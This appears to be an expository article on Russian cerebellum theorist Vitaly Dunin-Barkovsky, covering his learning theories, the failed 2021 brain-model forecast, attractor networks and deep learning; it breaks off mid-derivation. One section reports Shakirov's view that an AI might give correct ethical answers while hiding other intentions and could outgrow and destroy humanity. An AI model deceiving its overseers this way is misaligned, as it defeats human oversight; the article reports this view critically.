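# Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky on reverse-engineering the brain and Russian AGI timelines

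## Cerebellum research and Russian neuroinformatics before 2011

Vitaly Lvovich Dunin-Barkovsky is a Russian theorist of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is important for learning and timing movements and also plays a part in cognition. His English papers use the spelling Witali (W. L.) Dunin-Barkowski. He helped found Russia's neural network society and later made public forecasts about machines that would match the human brain. In February 2012 he told a congress in Moscow that a full-scale working model of the brain would probably be assembled no later than 2021, according to Тучина's (2012) report in a Russian philosophy journal, *Международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»*. The forecast is worth following up because it names a year that has now passed and came from a working specialist who had been publishing on neural circuits since at least 1986.

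Strong AI means a machine whose general intelligence is at least that of a human. Dunin-Barkovsky uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing. In *Toward and beyond human-level AI, volume II*, Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban (2023) use all three terms and contrast a universal intellect of the human type with existing AI systems, which they describe as "specialized gadgets" for limited sets of problems.

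Reverse engineering of the brain is one proposed way to build AGI. Researchers work out from data how the brain's circuits process information, and engineers then build a machine on the same principles. This was the aim of Rebrain 2045, the project behind the 2012 forecast. Whole brain emulation means copying one particular brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its behaviour. It is more demanding because it leaves much less freedom to omit details that the general principles don't require. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it at the same congress as a route to very long life, since a person running as a computer model could have backup copies.

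### From Soviet neurocybernetics to a national society

Dunin-Barkovsky's background was in Soviet neurocybernetics, the study of control and information in the nervous system. He worked at the Institute for Information Transmission Problems in Moscow. Neurotree, an online family tree of neuroscientists, places him there after Nikolai Bernstein and Victor Gurfinkel, both physiologists of movement, and before Ilya Rybak, later of Drexel University's medical school in Philadelphia. Because its users compile it, the tree is weak evidence of who taught whom, but a theorist in that company had good reason to study the cerebellum. He also presented the theory of neural circuits to physicists in *Multineuronal structures* (Dunin-Barkovskii, 1986), a three-page paper in the meetings section of the Soviet journal *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk*.

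Soviet researchers formed their first neural network society in 1988, at a conference on neurocomputer architecture in Pushchino. A congress on 18 April 1991 turned it into the Russian Neural Networks Society, according to the website of the society's Neuroinformatics-2020 conference. Dunin-Barkovsky seems to have led it from the start, since a 1991 newsletter of the IEEE Neural Networks Council describes him as the society's president. That August he was in the United States to plan a joint symposium, staying with the engineer Wesley Snyder in North Carolina, when the coup against Gorbachev began. He tried to phone his family in Moscow but got only a message that no calls were permitted.

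The symposium took place in Rostov-on-Don in October 1992. Dunin-Barkowski, Marks and Snyder (1992), in *Preface*, explained why the Russians wanted Western colleagues to come to them. Neural network research had flourished in the USSR while the field was in recession in the West, but Soviet researchers had been unable to travel for political reasons, and now they couldn't afford to. The preface also described an aim to reverse-engineer the brain, though not by that name, twenty years before Rebrain 2045. The two societies hoped to work together "to understand the principles underlying the high performance of natural neural systems", and then to use those principles in neurocomputers.

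The 2012 congress report calls Dunin-Barkovsky founder and honorary president of the "Russian Association of Neuroinformatics", which is most likely the Russian Neural Networks Society under another name. In Russian usage, neuroinformatics is the joint study of artificial neural networks and of information processing in the nervous system, and the association's Russian name uses that word where the English name has "neural networks". The title page of МИФИ's *Лекции по нейроинформатике* (2008), a volume of lectures from the tenth Neuroinformatics conference, lists the association among the organisers. Ushakov (2024), in *About the International Annual Scientific and Technical Conference “Neuroinformatics”*, also names the association (RASNI) as the conference's organiser, and Ushakov was a vice president of the Russian Neural Networks Society in 2020. That year, Sergei Shumsky was the society's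 president and Dunin-Barkovsky held the title "President-Founder". Dunin-Barkovsky was already honorary president in 2012, so he had given up the working presidency by then, though the exact date is unclear.

The annual conferences became the community's main meeting place. The tenth was held in 2008, which puts the first in 1999, and the nineteenth drew more than two hundred Russian and foreign scientists to Moscow, according to MEPhI's *International Conference "Neuroinformatics-2017" starts in Moscow* (2017). The programme covers neurobiology, brain–computer interfaces, applied neural networks and deep learning, so brain theorists and engineers attend the same sessions. Dunin-Barkovsky was still involved in 2020, when he co-chaired the organising and programme committees of the national congress that included that year's conference.

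By the end of the 1990s he was also working in America. *Cerebellar learning* (Dunin-Barkowski and Wunsch, 1999) lists both men at the Applied Computational Intelligence Laboratory at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, and he developed his cerebellar theory of those years jointly with Donald Wunsch. He also studied the neural control of breathing. Exaly's automatic index, *Witali L Dunin-Barkowski publications by year*, includes papers from 2000 and 2002 on what drives the respiratory system during sleep. He later worked at the Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

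### The cerebellar circuit

The cerebellum attracts theorists because its wiring is regular and anatomists know it well. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026) gives figures for the human brain. About 40 million nerve fibres run down from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and most of them send a branch to relay stations in the brainstem. From there, mossy fibres carry the signals to some 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, tiny neurons that make up more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Each granule cell takes input from only four or five mossy fibres, often from different sources, so it responds to its own small combination of events.

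The granule cells send out long thin axons, the parallel fibres, which connect to the much larger Purkinje cells. One human Purkinje cell receives about a million of these connections. It fires 50 to 70 times a second without any special stimulus and inhibits the cells of the cerebellar nuclei, through which signals leave the cerebellum. When a Purkinje cell slows, this inhibition lifts and the nuclear cells fire vigorously.

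Each Purkinje cell also has one climbing fibre, or occasionally two, from a brainstem structure called the inferior olive. A climbing fibre fires between zero and three times a second, far less than the parallel fibres combined, but each spike strongly affects the synapses (the connections between neurons) that the parallel fibres make with the cell. This arrangement looks much like learning with a teacher, because a million inputs carry information about the current situation and one rarely active input changes how much each of them counts.

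### The Marr–Albus–Ito theory

David Marr, Masao Ito and James Albus each proposed a version of this idea between 1969 and 1971. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, put the common core into a few lines of algebra. Let $x_i$ be the activity of parallel fibre $i$ and $w_i$ the strength of its synapse. The firing rate $y$ of the Purkinje cell is then a weighted sum:

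$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Let $c$ be the firing rate of the climbing fibre and $c_0$ its resting rate. After each experience the synapses change by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(c - c_0)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. If the climbing fibre fires more than usual, the synapses of the active parallel fibres weaken. If it falls silent, they grow stronger. Synapses whose fibres were inactive stay as they were. When $c - c_0$ equals the cell's error, this rule is ordinary gradient descent: each step moves the weights in the direction that shrinks the squared error fastest.

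Suppose a cell has three parallel fibres with strengths 30, 20 and 10, and $\eta$ is 1. A tone activates the first two fibres, so the cell fires at 30 + 20 = 50 spikes a second. A puff of air then hits the eye, and the climbing fibre's firing rate rises from its resting value of 1 to 3. Both active synapses weaken by 2, so the next tone produces 28 + 18 = 46. After five such pairings the response is down to 30, the cerebellar nuclei can fire more easily, and the eyelid closes before the puff arrives. However, the response to a different sound that activates the second and third fibres has also dropped, from 30 to 20, although no puff ever followed that sound. Marr proposed that the huge number of granule cells limits this interference. If each situation activates its own sparse set of them, two situations will seldom share many synapses.

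Marr thought the climbing fibre strengthened the synapses and served as a teaching signal, a model answer for the cell to copy. Albus and Ito thought it weakened them, and Ito took it for an error signal. Experiments by Ito's group in the 1980s found weakening, and later work found strengthening when parallel fibres fire without the climbing fibre. Kawato and colleagues point out that these findings count against Marr's reading, because under such a rule the cell would learn the opposite of the model answer.

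A climbing fibre rests at about one spike a second, so it can signal "too much" by firing more but can hardly fire less to signal "too little". A 2026 modelling paper, *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding*, still lists the all-or-none nature of climbing-fibre signals among the theory's unresolved problems.

### Learning by phase

Dunin-Barkovsky's main contribution deals with this part of the theory. In *Phase-based storage of information in the Cerebellum* (1999), Wunsch and Dunin-Barkowski built on then-recent work by Kenyon and colleagues, who stressed that parallel-fibre synapses must be able to both strengthen and weaken. Wunsch and Dunin-Barkowski proposed that the cerebellum uses the phase of climbing-fibre firing, the point in a repeating cycle when the fibre spikes, to store information. In their model, the change in a synapse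 depends on the interval between the granule cell's spike and the climbing fibre's spike.

The idea is attractive because the timing of a spike can carry more detail than a count of spikes. A climbing fibre fires zero, one, two or perhaps three times in a second, so the count is a crude measure, but a single spike can occur at any moment within that second. If the timing determines how much each synapse changes and in which direction, a slow fibre can still set a finely graded memory. The weights here depend on when the climbing fibre fires, whereas in the previous section's rule they depend on how often it fires.

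The 1999 work showed that such a system could tune itself properly when the signal to be learned was constant, or changed in steps and stayed flat between them. Signals in real movements are rarely this simple. *Phase-based Cerebellar Learning of Dynamic Signals* (Dunin-Barkowski and Wunsch, 2000) examined what happens when the signal keeps changing, and whether the cells of the cerebellar nuclei, which the simple model left out, would spoil the result. In computer simulations, the Purkinje cell learned to reproduce changing signals that reached the climbing-fibre cell from outside. The system could also interpolate between values it had met and learn a relation from examples in random order. In a mathematical analysis and further simulations, adding the nuclei gave the same results as the simplified network.

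This shows that the mechanism could work, but not that the cerebellum uses it. The 1999 paper suggested experiments, but simulations cannot replace recordings from live Purkinje cells. The theory also did not catch on. Exaly counts four citations of the 2000 paper, compared with 44 for a paper from the same year on breathing in sleeping cats. In 2023, Dunin-Barkovsky was still citing the 2000 paper among "probably unduly overlooked ideas" about the cerebellum.

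The model also takes the meaning of the climbing fibre's signal as given, but neuroscientists have not settled what the signal means. Some experiments still support the classical answer, that it signals a motor error. In a 2025 study, *Control of tongue movements by the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum*, animals licked food from tubes set at an awkward angle and missed about 15% of the time. Climbing fibres fired strongly when the tongue hit the far edge of the tube, and their firing dropped when the tongue went in. The evidence from reward learning is less clear. Diedrichsen and McDougle describe work on rodents in which climbing fibres responded to unexpected rewards, missing rewards and predictions of reward. Often the signal marked an outcome as surprising without distinguishing a good surprise from a bad one. The learning rule above needs a sign to determine which way to change the synapses.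 A phase code might be able to carry that sign, but researchers would have to find it in the timing of real spikes.

### From one circuit to the whole brain

Dunin-Barkovsky's work on the cerebellum may explain his later confidence that the entire brain could be decoded, despite his knowing these difficulties, though this link is an inference. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons and repeats nearly the same small circuit throughout. Its wiring diagram fits on a page, and the core of the leading theory fits in two equations. If the same circuit serves eye movements, conditioned blinks and, as later work indicates, language and social cognition, then finding its principle would explain a very large part of the brain at once. Someone who had studied it could easily suppose that a short list of principles would also explain the rest of the brain, given enough data and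 a few good theorists.

Pemberton, Apps and colleagues (2021) also make the first half of this argument explicitly in *Cortico-cerebellar networks as decoupling neural interfaces*. They took the cerebellum's uniform structure, together with evidence of its role in cognition, to suggest that it performs one universal function. They attached a cerebellum-like module to an artificial neural network and had it predict the network's feedback before the feedback arrived. The combined network learned faster on tasks from line drawing to image captioning. The approach appeals to engineers because a guess about a brain circuit can lead to a useful machine component, as it did here.

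Kawato and colleagues think the step from one circuit to one function is poorly supported. Identical circuits can perform different computations, and different regions of the cerebellum receive very different inputs, some almost straight from the sense organs and some from the higher association areas of the cortex. Diedrichsen and McDougle report very little progress in finding the universal function, and growing evidence that the circuit itself varies from region to region. The second half of the argument looks weaker still, because the neocortex is much less uniform than the cerebellum, and success with the cerebellum would not guarantee success with the neocortex. Dunin-Barkovsky has conceded part of the point. In their 2023 editorial, he and Gorban wrote that theoreticians and experimentalists disagree about even the crude details of how the cerebellar circuit works.

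## The 2045 Initiative and the plan to model the brain by 2021

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian entrepreneur who had made his money in internet media, gave Dunin-Barkovsky the chance to try this reasoning on the whole brain. In February 2011 Itskov founded the movement "Russia 2045", called the 2045 Initiative abroad. It aims to transfer human personality to artificial bodies by 2045. The movement had more than 15,000 supporters when Тучина reported on its first congress, and about twice as many a year later.

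The technical plan, Avatar, had four stages. *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* (The Moscow Times, 2013) gives Itskov's dates for them. By 2020, people would control robots remotely with their brains. By 2025, surgeons would be able to move a living brain into a life-support system, possibly a robot body. By 2035, a mind could move into a computer, and by 2045, artificial brains would control bodies resembling holograms. The newspaper judged the timetable unrealistic, based on what the neuroscientists Itskov had invited told the audience.

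An artificial brain was due at the third stage, Avatar C. A working brain model in 2021 would have been fourteen years early, leaving time for the harder job of making the model match a particular person.

### The Moscow schedule, February 2012

About 1,500 people attended the Moscow congress over three days. Dunin-Barkovsky presented a Russian project to reverse-engineer the brain, which Itskov's movement had initiated. Тучина quotes his schedule, which set aside 2013 for analysing experimental data about how the brain works and 2014 for finding and describing its working principles. He hoped to have an adequate scheme of the brain by the end of 2015. Alexander Galushkin, a specialist in neurocomputers, had told the congress the day before that his group would have hardware ready by then to run the scheme. Dunin-Barkovsky said a full-scale working model would "probably" be assembled no later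 than 2021.

The plan oddly allows only three years for the science, which was the part nobody knew how to do, and up to six for the engineering. Even the theory of the cerebellum, his own speciality, was still in dispute. He also gave no test for an "adequate" scheme or a "full-scale" model, at least in the words Тучина quotes. Still, on any ordinary reading, the 2021 forecast requires a working machine that models the whole brain.

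### Rebrain 2045 in New York, June 2013

The second congress met at Lincoln Center on 15 and 16 June 2013. By then the project was called Rebrain 2045 and had funding from Russia 2045. Dunin-Barkovsky headed its David Marr Internet Laboratory, named after the cerebellar theorist, and presented the work with Ksenia Solovyeva, a member of the laboratory. Tuchina and Randal Koene, the Initiative's science director, reported that the group had already formulated the main principles of information processing in the cortex and the cerebellum, and planned to have the basic data for a working prototype of an artificial human brain by 2016.

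"By 2016" and "by the end of 2015" are practically the same deadline, but what he promised had changed. A basic set of data sounds like less than a scheme of the brain, so he may have been promising less. On the other hand, data good enough to build a prototype from might be the same scheme under another name. Koene and Тучина don't mention 2021, so there is no sign that he had moved or repeated that date.

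The statement that the principles had been "formulated" is harder to accept, because it would put the project ahead of the plan he had presented in Moscow, which scheduled them for 2014. "Formulated" may only mean that the group had written down its hypotheses. For the cerebellum it can hardly mean more, given the disagreements he later conceded.

Both congress reports also come from insiders. GF2045's *Acknowledgements* list a Maria Tuchina among the congress staff, and Koene worked for the Initiative. Their reports are good evidence of what Dunin-Barkovsky promised but weak evidence of how much he had achieved. Dates also changed when claims were repeated. Koene wrote in *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York* that a project to emulate a fruit fly's brain could feasibly begin by 2018, but Dambrot (2013), in *The world according to Itskov*, gave 2018 as the projected date of success. The Moscow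 schedule is less likely to have been changed in this way because it survives as a direct quotation.

### From published data to a circuit scheme

Koene described Rebrain 2045 as theoretical work, distinct from his own subject, whole brain emulation. To copy a particular brain, he needed new instruments to map its wiring and record what each part does. Rebrain 2045 could do without them if the principles by which the brain works could be found in data others had already collected.

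*Models of Innate Neural Attractors and Their Applications for Neural Information Processing* (Solovyeva et al., 2016) gives the clearest account of the method. Dunin-Barkovsky wrote it with Solovyeva, Iakov Karandashev and Alex Zhavoronkov of the company Insilico Medicine. The August 2015 preprint starts from an analogy with computers, which engineers build from standard operations and standard circuits. If brains work in a similar way, they should use a finite list of circuit principles, and Dunin-Barkovsky and his co-authors hoped for fewer than 1,000. One way to finish reverse-engineering the brain would be to find these principles one at a time until the list is complete.

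The paper shows how one entry gets onto the list. It starts from other laboratories' experiments on slices of cortex, which indicated that many connections between neurons are inborn rather than learned. It then proposes a rule by which growing neurons could find the right partners, and simulates networks wired by that rule to see what they can compute. Finally, it offers two ways of plotting neural activity that would reveal such a network in a living brain. It tests these plots only on its own simulations and leaves the last step, comparing them with recordings from real neurons, to others.

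### What an attractor network does

The principle is the attractor network, a group of connected neurons that settles into one of several stable patterns of activity. In a simple network of eight neurons, neurons 1 to 4 all excite one another, and so do neurons 5 to 8, with no connections between the two groups. At each step the four neurons with the most input fire. If a noisy signal switches on neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, neuron 4 receives three units of excitation, neurons 1, 2 and 3 receive two each, neurons 6, 7 and 8 receive one each, and neuron 5 receives none. At the next step neurons 1 to 4 fire, and they keep firing because each gets support from the other three. The network has restored a complete pattern from a damaged one.

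In the usual theory, such groups form through learning, as neurons that are often active together become connected. Solovyeva and colleagues instead gave each neuron a random set of "molecular markers" and connected any two neurons that shared one. A neuron with several markers belongs to several groups, so in one experiment 300 neurons held 100 patterns of 20 neurons each, whereas separate groups would have allowed only 15. After training on its inputs, the network kept producing the right pattern with up to 50% noise. The same neurons without connections between them didn't have this resistance to noise.

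Separate patterns can represent separate things, such as faces or words. For a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the direction an animal's head points, the group arranged the markers in a ring and connected neurons whose markers lay close together on it. The stable patterns then also form a ring, and each differs from the next by one neuron that drops out and one that joins. In a network of 300 neurons with three markers each, about 15 neurons were active at a time. When the simulation made active neurons tire, the activity moved around the whole ring in 1,225 time steps and passed through 900 patterns, three times the number of neurons.

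There is a limit to this economy. Let $N$ be the number of neurons, $k$ the number of markers on each, $L$ the number active at once, and $\delta$ the distance on the ring within which two markers cause a connection. Each neuron then excites about $2\delta k$ others, so the chance that it excites any given one is $2\delta k/N$. A neuron outside the pattern joins it by mistake if all $L$ active neurons happen to excite it, which has probability $(2\delta k/N)^L$. There are nearly $N$ such outsiders. Keeping the total risk of a mistake below one in five requires

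$$k < \frac{N}{2\delta\,\sqrt[L]{5N}}$$

For 300 neurons, with $\delta = 12$ and $L = 15$, the formula allows 7.7 markers per neuron, and the simulated networks reached 5. For 1,200 neurons, it allows 28, and they reached 21. The theory gets the general trend right but somewhat overestimates the number of markers.

A similar count gives a limit on how many quantities one network can represent at once. For a network of 10,000 to 50,000 neurons, the usual estimate for one column of human cortex, the authors calculated a limit of seven or eight quantities if each has ten distinguishable values, and three or four if each has a hundred.

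This is careful work on a real question, but it has the same weakness as Dunin-Barkovsky's phase theory of the cerebellum. The simulations show that inborn markers could build useful networks, but they do not show that brains contain such markers or use them this way. They also cover only a very small part of a brain. The paper describes its results as fragments of a future account of one kind of circuit.

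The preprint's acknowledgements credit a grant to Dunin-Barkovsky from the Russian Foundation for Basic Research, a state fund, with supporting the work "in part". They don't mention Rebrain 2045. Solovyeva had presented that project with him in New York, and the preprint cites his 2011 talk on brain reverse engineering, with a copy on the movement's website. These links aren't enough to show that Itskov paid for the paper.

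### Schierwagen's objection

A month before the Moscow congress, Andreas Schierwagen, a computer scientist at the University of Leipzig, argued in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) that projects of this kind must fail. He was criticizing Blue Brain and SyNAPSE, two large Western efforts to simulate brain circuits, but his argument also applies to Rebrain 2045.

Reverse engineering, he pointed out, assumes that a system $S$ comes apart into components whose properties stay the same in isolation, and that putting them back together restores the whole:

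$$S = S_1 \otimes S_2 \otimes \dots \otimes S_m$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the interactions between components. The method works if these interactions are much weaker than those inside each component, as in a clock or a radio. Researchers can then study each component alone, find its function and add the functions up.

Schierwagen had three reasons for thinking that brains are different. The first was anatomical. Many projects took the cortical column, a small vertical cylinder of neurons, as the repeating part, but columns vary between areas and species, and nobody had found the standard computation they were supposed to perform. One structure can also serve several functions, and one function can depend on neurons spread across the brain. The second reason was that very different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so researchers cannot tell from recordings of activity which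 circuit produced it. The third and most radical reason came from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that truly complex systems lose their essential nature when they are divided. If the brain is such a system, better data and faster computers won't help researchers understand it by taking it apart.

Someone looking for principles can fairly answer many of these objections. An attractor is a property of a whole network, so nobody needs to find it in one particular place. Overlap is not a problem either, because every neuron takes part in many patterns in the networks that Solovyeva and colleagues built. The problem of many possible circuits is serious for anyone who wants to copy a brain, but an engineer who wants an intelligent machine needs only one circuit that works. In using Rosen's argument, Schierwagen assumes that the brain belongs to the class of systems that cannot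 be divided. The findings he cites make this plausible for some parts and functions but fall well short of proving it for the whole brain.

The reply defends the search for principles better than it defends the schedule. The scheme due in 2015 had to describe how all the circuits work together, which a complete list of circuits wouldn't show, and strong interactions between the parts would make this the hardest step. Solovyeva and colleagues suggested that ring networks might drive one another like the gear wheels of a clock, and borrowed from Masao Ito the idea that people understand a mechanism when they can take it apart and reassemble it. Schierwagen argues that the brain isn't like a clock, and the suggestion doesn't answer him because the paper only discusses it for about a page, without simulating connected wheels.

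### What became of the dates

The early dates are hard to check because they refer to internal work. In 2013 and 2014 the group did publish on attractor networks and how they learn, mostly in Russian and partly through the Neuroinformatics conferences. This work fits the plan to describe principles in 2014, though on a much smaller scale. If the full list had close to a thousand entries, finishing it in one year would have meant finding almost three a day.

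Better evidence about the 2015 scheme comes from Dunin-Barkovsky himself. In August 2015, four months before the deadline, he and his co-authors wrote in the preprint that "there is still a long way to go until discovery of new principles". They would not have written that if an adequate scheme of the brain had been nearly ready. The same sentence suggests that the basic data for a prototype, due by 2016, would not be ready on time either, unless "basic" meant very little.

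The forecast failed. Nobody had built a full-scale working model of the human brain by the end of 2021, and nobody has since. Galushkin's hardware can't have been the main obstacle, because there was no scheme to run on it.

It is unclear how Rebrain 2045 ended or how much money it received. Koene wrote of "early funding from the 2045 Initiative", which suggests a starting sum more than a lasting commitment. The Moscow Times reported in June 2013 that Itskov had spent about $3 million promoting his vision, a figure that covers far more than one theoretical group. The project may have run out of money, but the scientific plan would have missed its dates even with a much larger budget.

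### How far away a human brain model is

One reason is that most of the necessary data didn't exist. In 2013 the only animal with a complete connectome, a map of all the connections between its neurons, was a roundworm with 302 neurons. A year spent analysing the literature could not have made up for that. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

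The next large target is a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites estimates from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the imaging would cost $200–300 million. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people must correct its mistakes, which would cost another $7–21 billion. If the costs grew in proportion to the number of neurons, imaging a human brain would cost around $300 billion and correcting the tracing would cost $9–26 trillion. Better software could cut the cost of corrections enormously, since it is nearly all human labour, but the microscopes would still have to scan the tissue.

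Even a perfect map of the connections between neurons would not be a working model, because it would not fully show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Koene's plan for emulation therefore included separate tools for recording function. Dunin-Barkovsky's approach needs less than emulation does, because a principle found in a cubic millimetre of cortex might hold for much of the rest. Maps of that size now exist, so theorists can test ideas like the inborn ring networks against them, which his group could not do in 2013.

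## The turn to deep learning and human teaching, 2016–2019

Before the first large brain maps were finished, Dunin-Barkovsky's group began to measure how far artificial networks had come without them. Shakirov, Solovyeva and Dunin-Barkowski's *Review of State-of-the-Art in Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared individual AI systems with human abilities to see what was still missing for human-level AI. Deep learning trains artificial neural networks with many layers by adjusting the strengths of their connections. It took off in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

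One of the review's comparisons is between the progress of language models and an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, of how well people predict English. Vladimir Shakirov had already worked out the numbers in his own paper, *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016). The joint review probably grew out of that paper, since their titles are similar and both use Shannon's estimate.

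### Perplexity as a human yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a system predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the system gave to word $i$ before the word appeared. Over $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i$$

$H$ is the average surprise per word, in bits. If a system gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The average is 2.5 bits and the perplexity is about 5.7, so the uncertainty is the same as in a choice among about 5.7 equally likely words.

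Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and counted the guesses. From the counts he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a human reader. Shakirov recalculated the lower figure as 0.648. An average word has 4.5 letters and a space, which gives a lower bound on human perplexity per word:

$$2^{0.648 \times 5.5} \approx 11.8$$

In early 2016 the best perplexity on a standard billion-word benchmark was 24.2. By this estimate, machines had to halve that figure to be sure of matching people.

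The bound is much less informative than it looks. The same formula gives a human perplexity of about 142 for Shannon's upper figure, so the machines of 2016 were already well inside the human range. Shakirov warned that 11.8 might be far below what people really achieve. His table lists a score of 8 for a network trained on IT helpdesk conversations, which beats the supposed human limit. Such conversations are repetitive, and perplexity depends on the text as much as on the predictor. *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts for English, French, German, and Spanish* (2023) even uses low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote a text, because machine prose tends to repeat itself.

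*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) describes two small experiments that tested people directly and found that even small language models were clearly better at predicting the next piece of text. It also rejects a widely cited human perplexity of about 12, close to Shakirov's figure, partly because the human and machine scores came from different texts. Small models of that time were not as intelligent as people, so passing the human score on this measure is weak evidence of AGI.

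Shakirov reasoned that a network that contradicts itself must be giving inappropriate words too much probability, so a low enough perplexity should bring coherent stories and common sense. He thought chatbots with these abilities might appear within the year. They didn't appear until the early 2020s, but he was right that better prediction would produce these abilities.

Shakirov's other score comparisons have a similar problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best systems' error rate fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 3.6% in 2015, against a reported human rate of 5.1%. In one test of Chinese-to-English translation, a network scored 40.06 and a human 35.76 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Yet elsewhere in the paper, he describes machine translation nearly comparable to professionals' work as still to come.

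He also argued from brain anatomy. By his count, artificial networks already performed the tasks of 70% of the cortex, such as vision, speech and learning from reward, at about human level. The cortex has a similar structure throughout, so he saw no particular reason why the remaining 30% should be much harder. Networks had gone from AlexNet to human level on ImageNet in less than three years, and he thought it reasonable to expect the same for reasoning, counting from a 2015 chatbot, which would have meant human-level reasoning by 2018. This argument again takes the doubtful step from one circuit to the whole brain. It is also doubtful because a network that labels photographs well doesn't do everything the visual cortex does. Shakirov's overall forecast was more cautious. He thought human-level AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years, or between 2021 and 2026.

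### Risks and benefits

The joint review also presents arguments from both sides about the risks and benefits of AI. Shakirov, its first author, gave his own view in a 2016 paper. He suggested that people could teach an AI human values using a large collection of ethical problems with agreed answers, but he also listed difficulties. Cultures disagree about the answers, examples from today's world might not carry over to a very powerful machine, and the machine might give the right answers while hiding other intentions.

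On the pessimistic side, companies and countries that give their AI the most freedom would outcompete the careful ones. A human-level system could copy itself, learn from thousands of conversations at once and quickly become far more capable than people. If it were indifferent to humanity, it might destroy us as a side effect of pursuing other aims. Shakirov put the probability of human extinction within ten years of human-level AI at 75 to 99%, but gave no calculation. He was the paper's only author, so the estimate can't be attributed to Dunin-Barkovsky.

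### The Pavlov principle

Dunin-Barkovsky had meanwhile identified Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist known for his work on conditioned reflexes in dogs, as a forerunner of deep learning. Kolesnichenko, Martynov and colleagues (2019), in *Современный передовой уровень искусственного интеллекта для умной медицины*, name him as scientific director of the Russian AI project iPavlov and quote his "Pavlov principle", which he and Solovyeva had presented at the 2016 Neuroinformatics conference. Under this principle, each connection in a network of neurons changes gradually in response to local signals: an error signal and the activity of the neurons it joins. As the network runs, it comes to work without errors.

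The cerebellar learning rule, in which the climbing fibre supplies the error signal, fits this description. The principle therefore looks like the cerebellar theory extended to neural networks in general.

It is too strong as a general law. Suppose a single neuron must fire when either of two inputs is active, but not when both are. Each input alone has to push the neuron over its threshold, so the two together push it further over, and no amount of learning will stop it from firing. Adding neurons in an intermediate layer solves this problem, but then something has to determine which of them should change when the output is wrong, and by how much.

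In *A Way toward Human Level Artificial Intelligence*, Dunin-Barkowski and Shakirov (2019) started their plan for AGI from Pavlov's view that many interacting conditioned reflexes could explain human intelligence. They wrote that deep learning had proved him right, because intelligent properties emerged in networks through simple changes to many connections.

Pavlov did picture the brain as a vast network. In a 1924 lecture, *Lectures on the Work of the Cerebral Hemisphere, Lecture One*, he described the human cerebral hemispheres as billions of cells joined by countless branches. However, the success of deep learning supports any theory in which learning changes connections, including theories that reject Pavlov's account of how the brain works. *Ivan Pavlov conditioned reflexes and experimental neuroses* names the Polish scientist Jerzy Konorski as an important critic of that account. AlexNet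 showed that a network with many adjustable connections can learn to recognise objects, but it did not show that human thought consists of conditioned reflexes.

### Backpropagation and feedback alignment

The next premise is that brains learn much as artificial networks do. The standard way to train a deep network is backpropagation, which passes the output error backwards to find how each connection should change. Neuroscientists had long thought that brains couldn't do this. In *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) found a way around one of the main objections, and Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov relied heavily on their result.

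Take a network with input $\mathbf{x}$, a hidden layer $\mathbf{h} = W_0\mathbf{x}$ and output $\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{h}$, where $W_0$ and $W$ are tables of connection strengths. If the correct output is $\mathbf{y}^*$, the error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{y}^* - \mathbf{y}$. Backpropagation tells the hidden layer to change by

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_{\text{BP}} = W^{T}\mathbf{e}$$

where $W^T$ is the same table of strengths used in the reverse direction. Each hidden neuron is corrected in proportion to its influence on the error. In a brain, the feedback pathway would need exact copies of all the forward strengths, and synapses carry signals only one way. Lillicrap and colleagues replaced $W^T$ with a table $B$ of random numbers that never change:

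$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_{\text{FA}} = B\mathbf{e}$$

They called the method feedback alignment. Under both rules, the network then adjusts $W_0$ in proportion to $\Delta\mathbf{h}\,\mathbf{x}^T$ and $W$ in proportion to $\mathbf{e}\,\mathbf{h}^T$.

Suppose two hidden neurons feed one output with strengths 0.8 and −0.3, and the output is too low by 1. Backpropagation raises the first neuron by 0.8 and lowers the second by 0.3, which raises the output by 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73. With random feedback of 0.5 and 0.6, both neurons go up. The output still rises, by 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22, so the correction is clumsy but useful. If the first forward strength were 0.2, though, the output would move by 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, the wrong way. Random feedback helps as long as, on average,

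$$\mathbf{e}^{T} W B\,\mathbf{e} > 0$$

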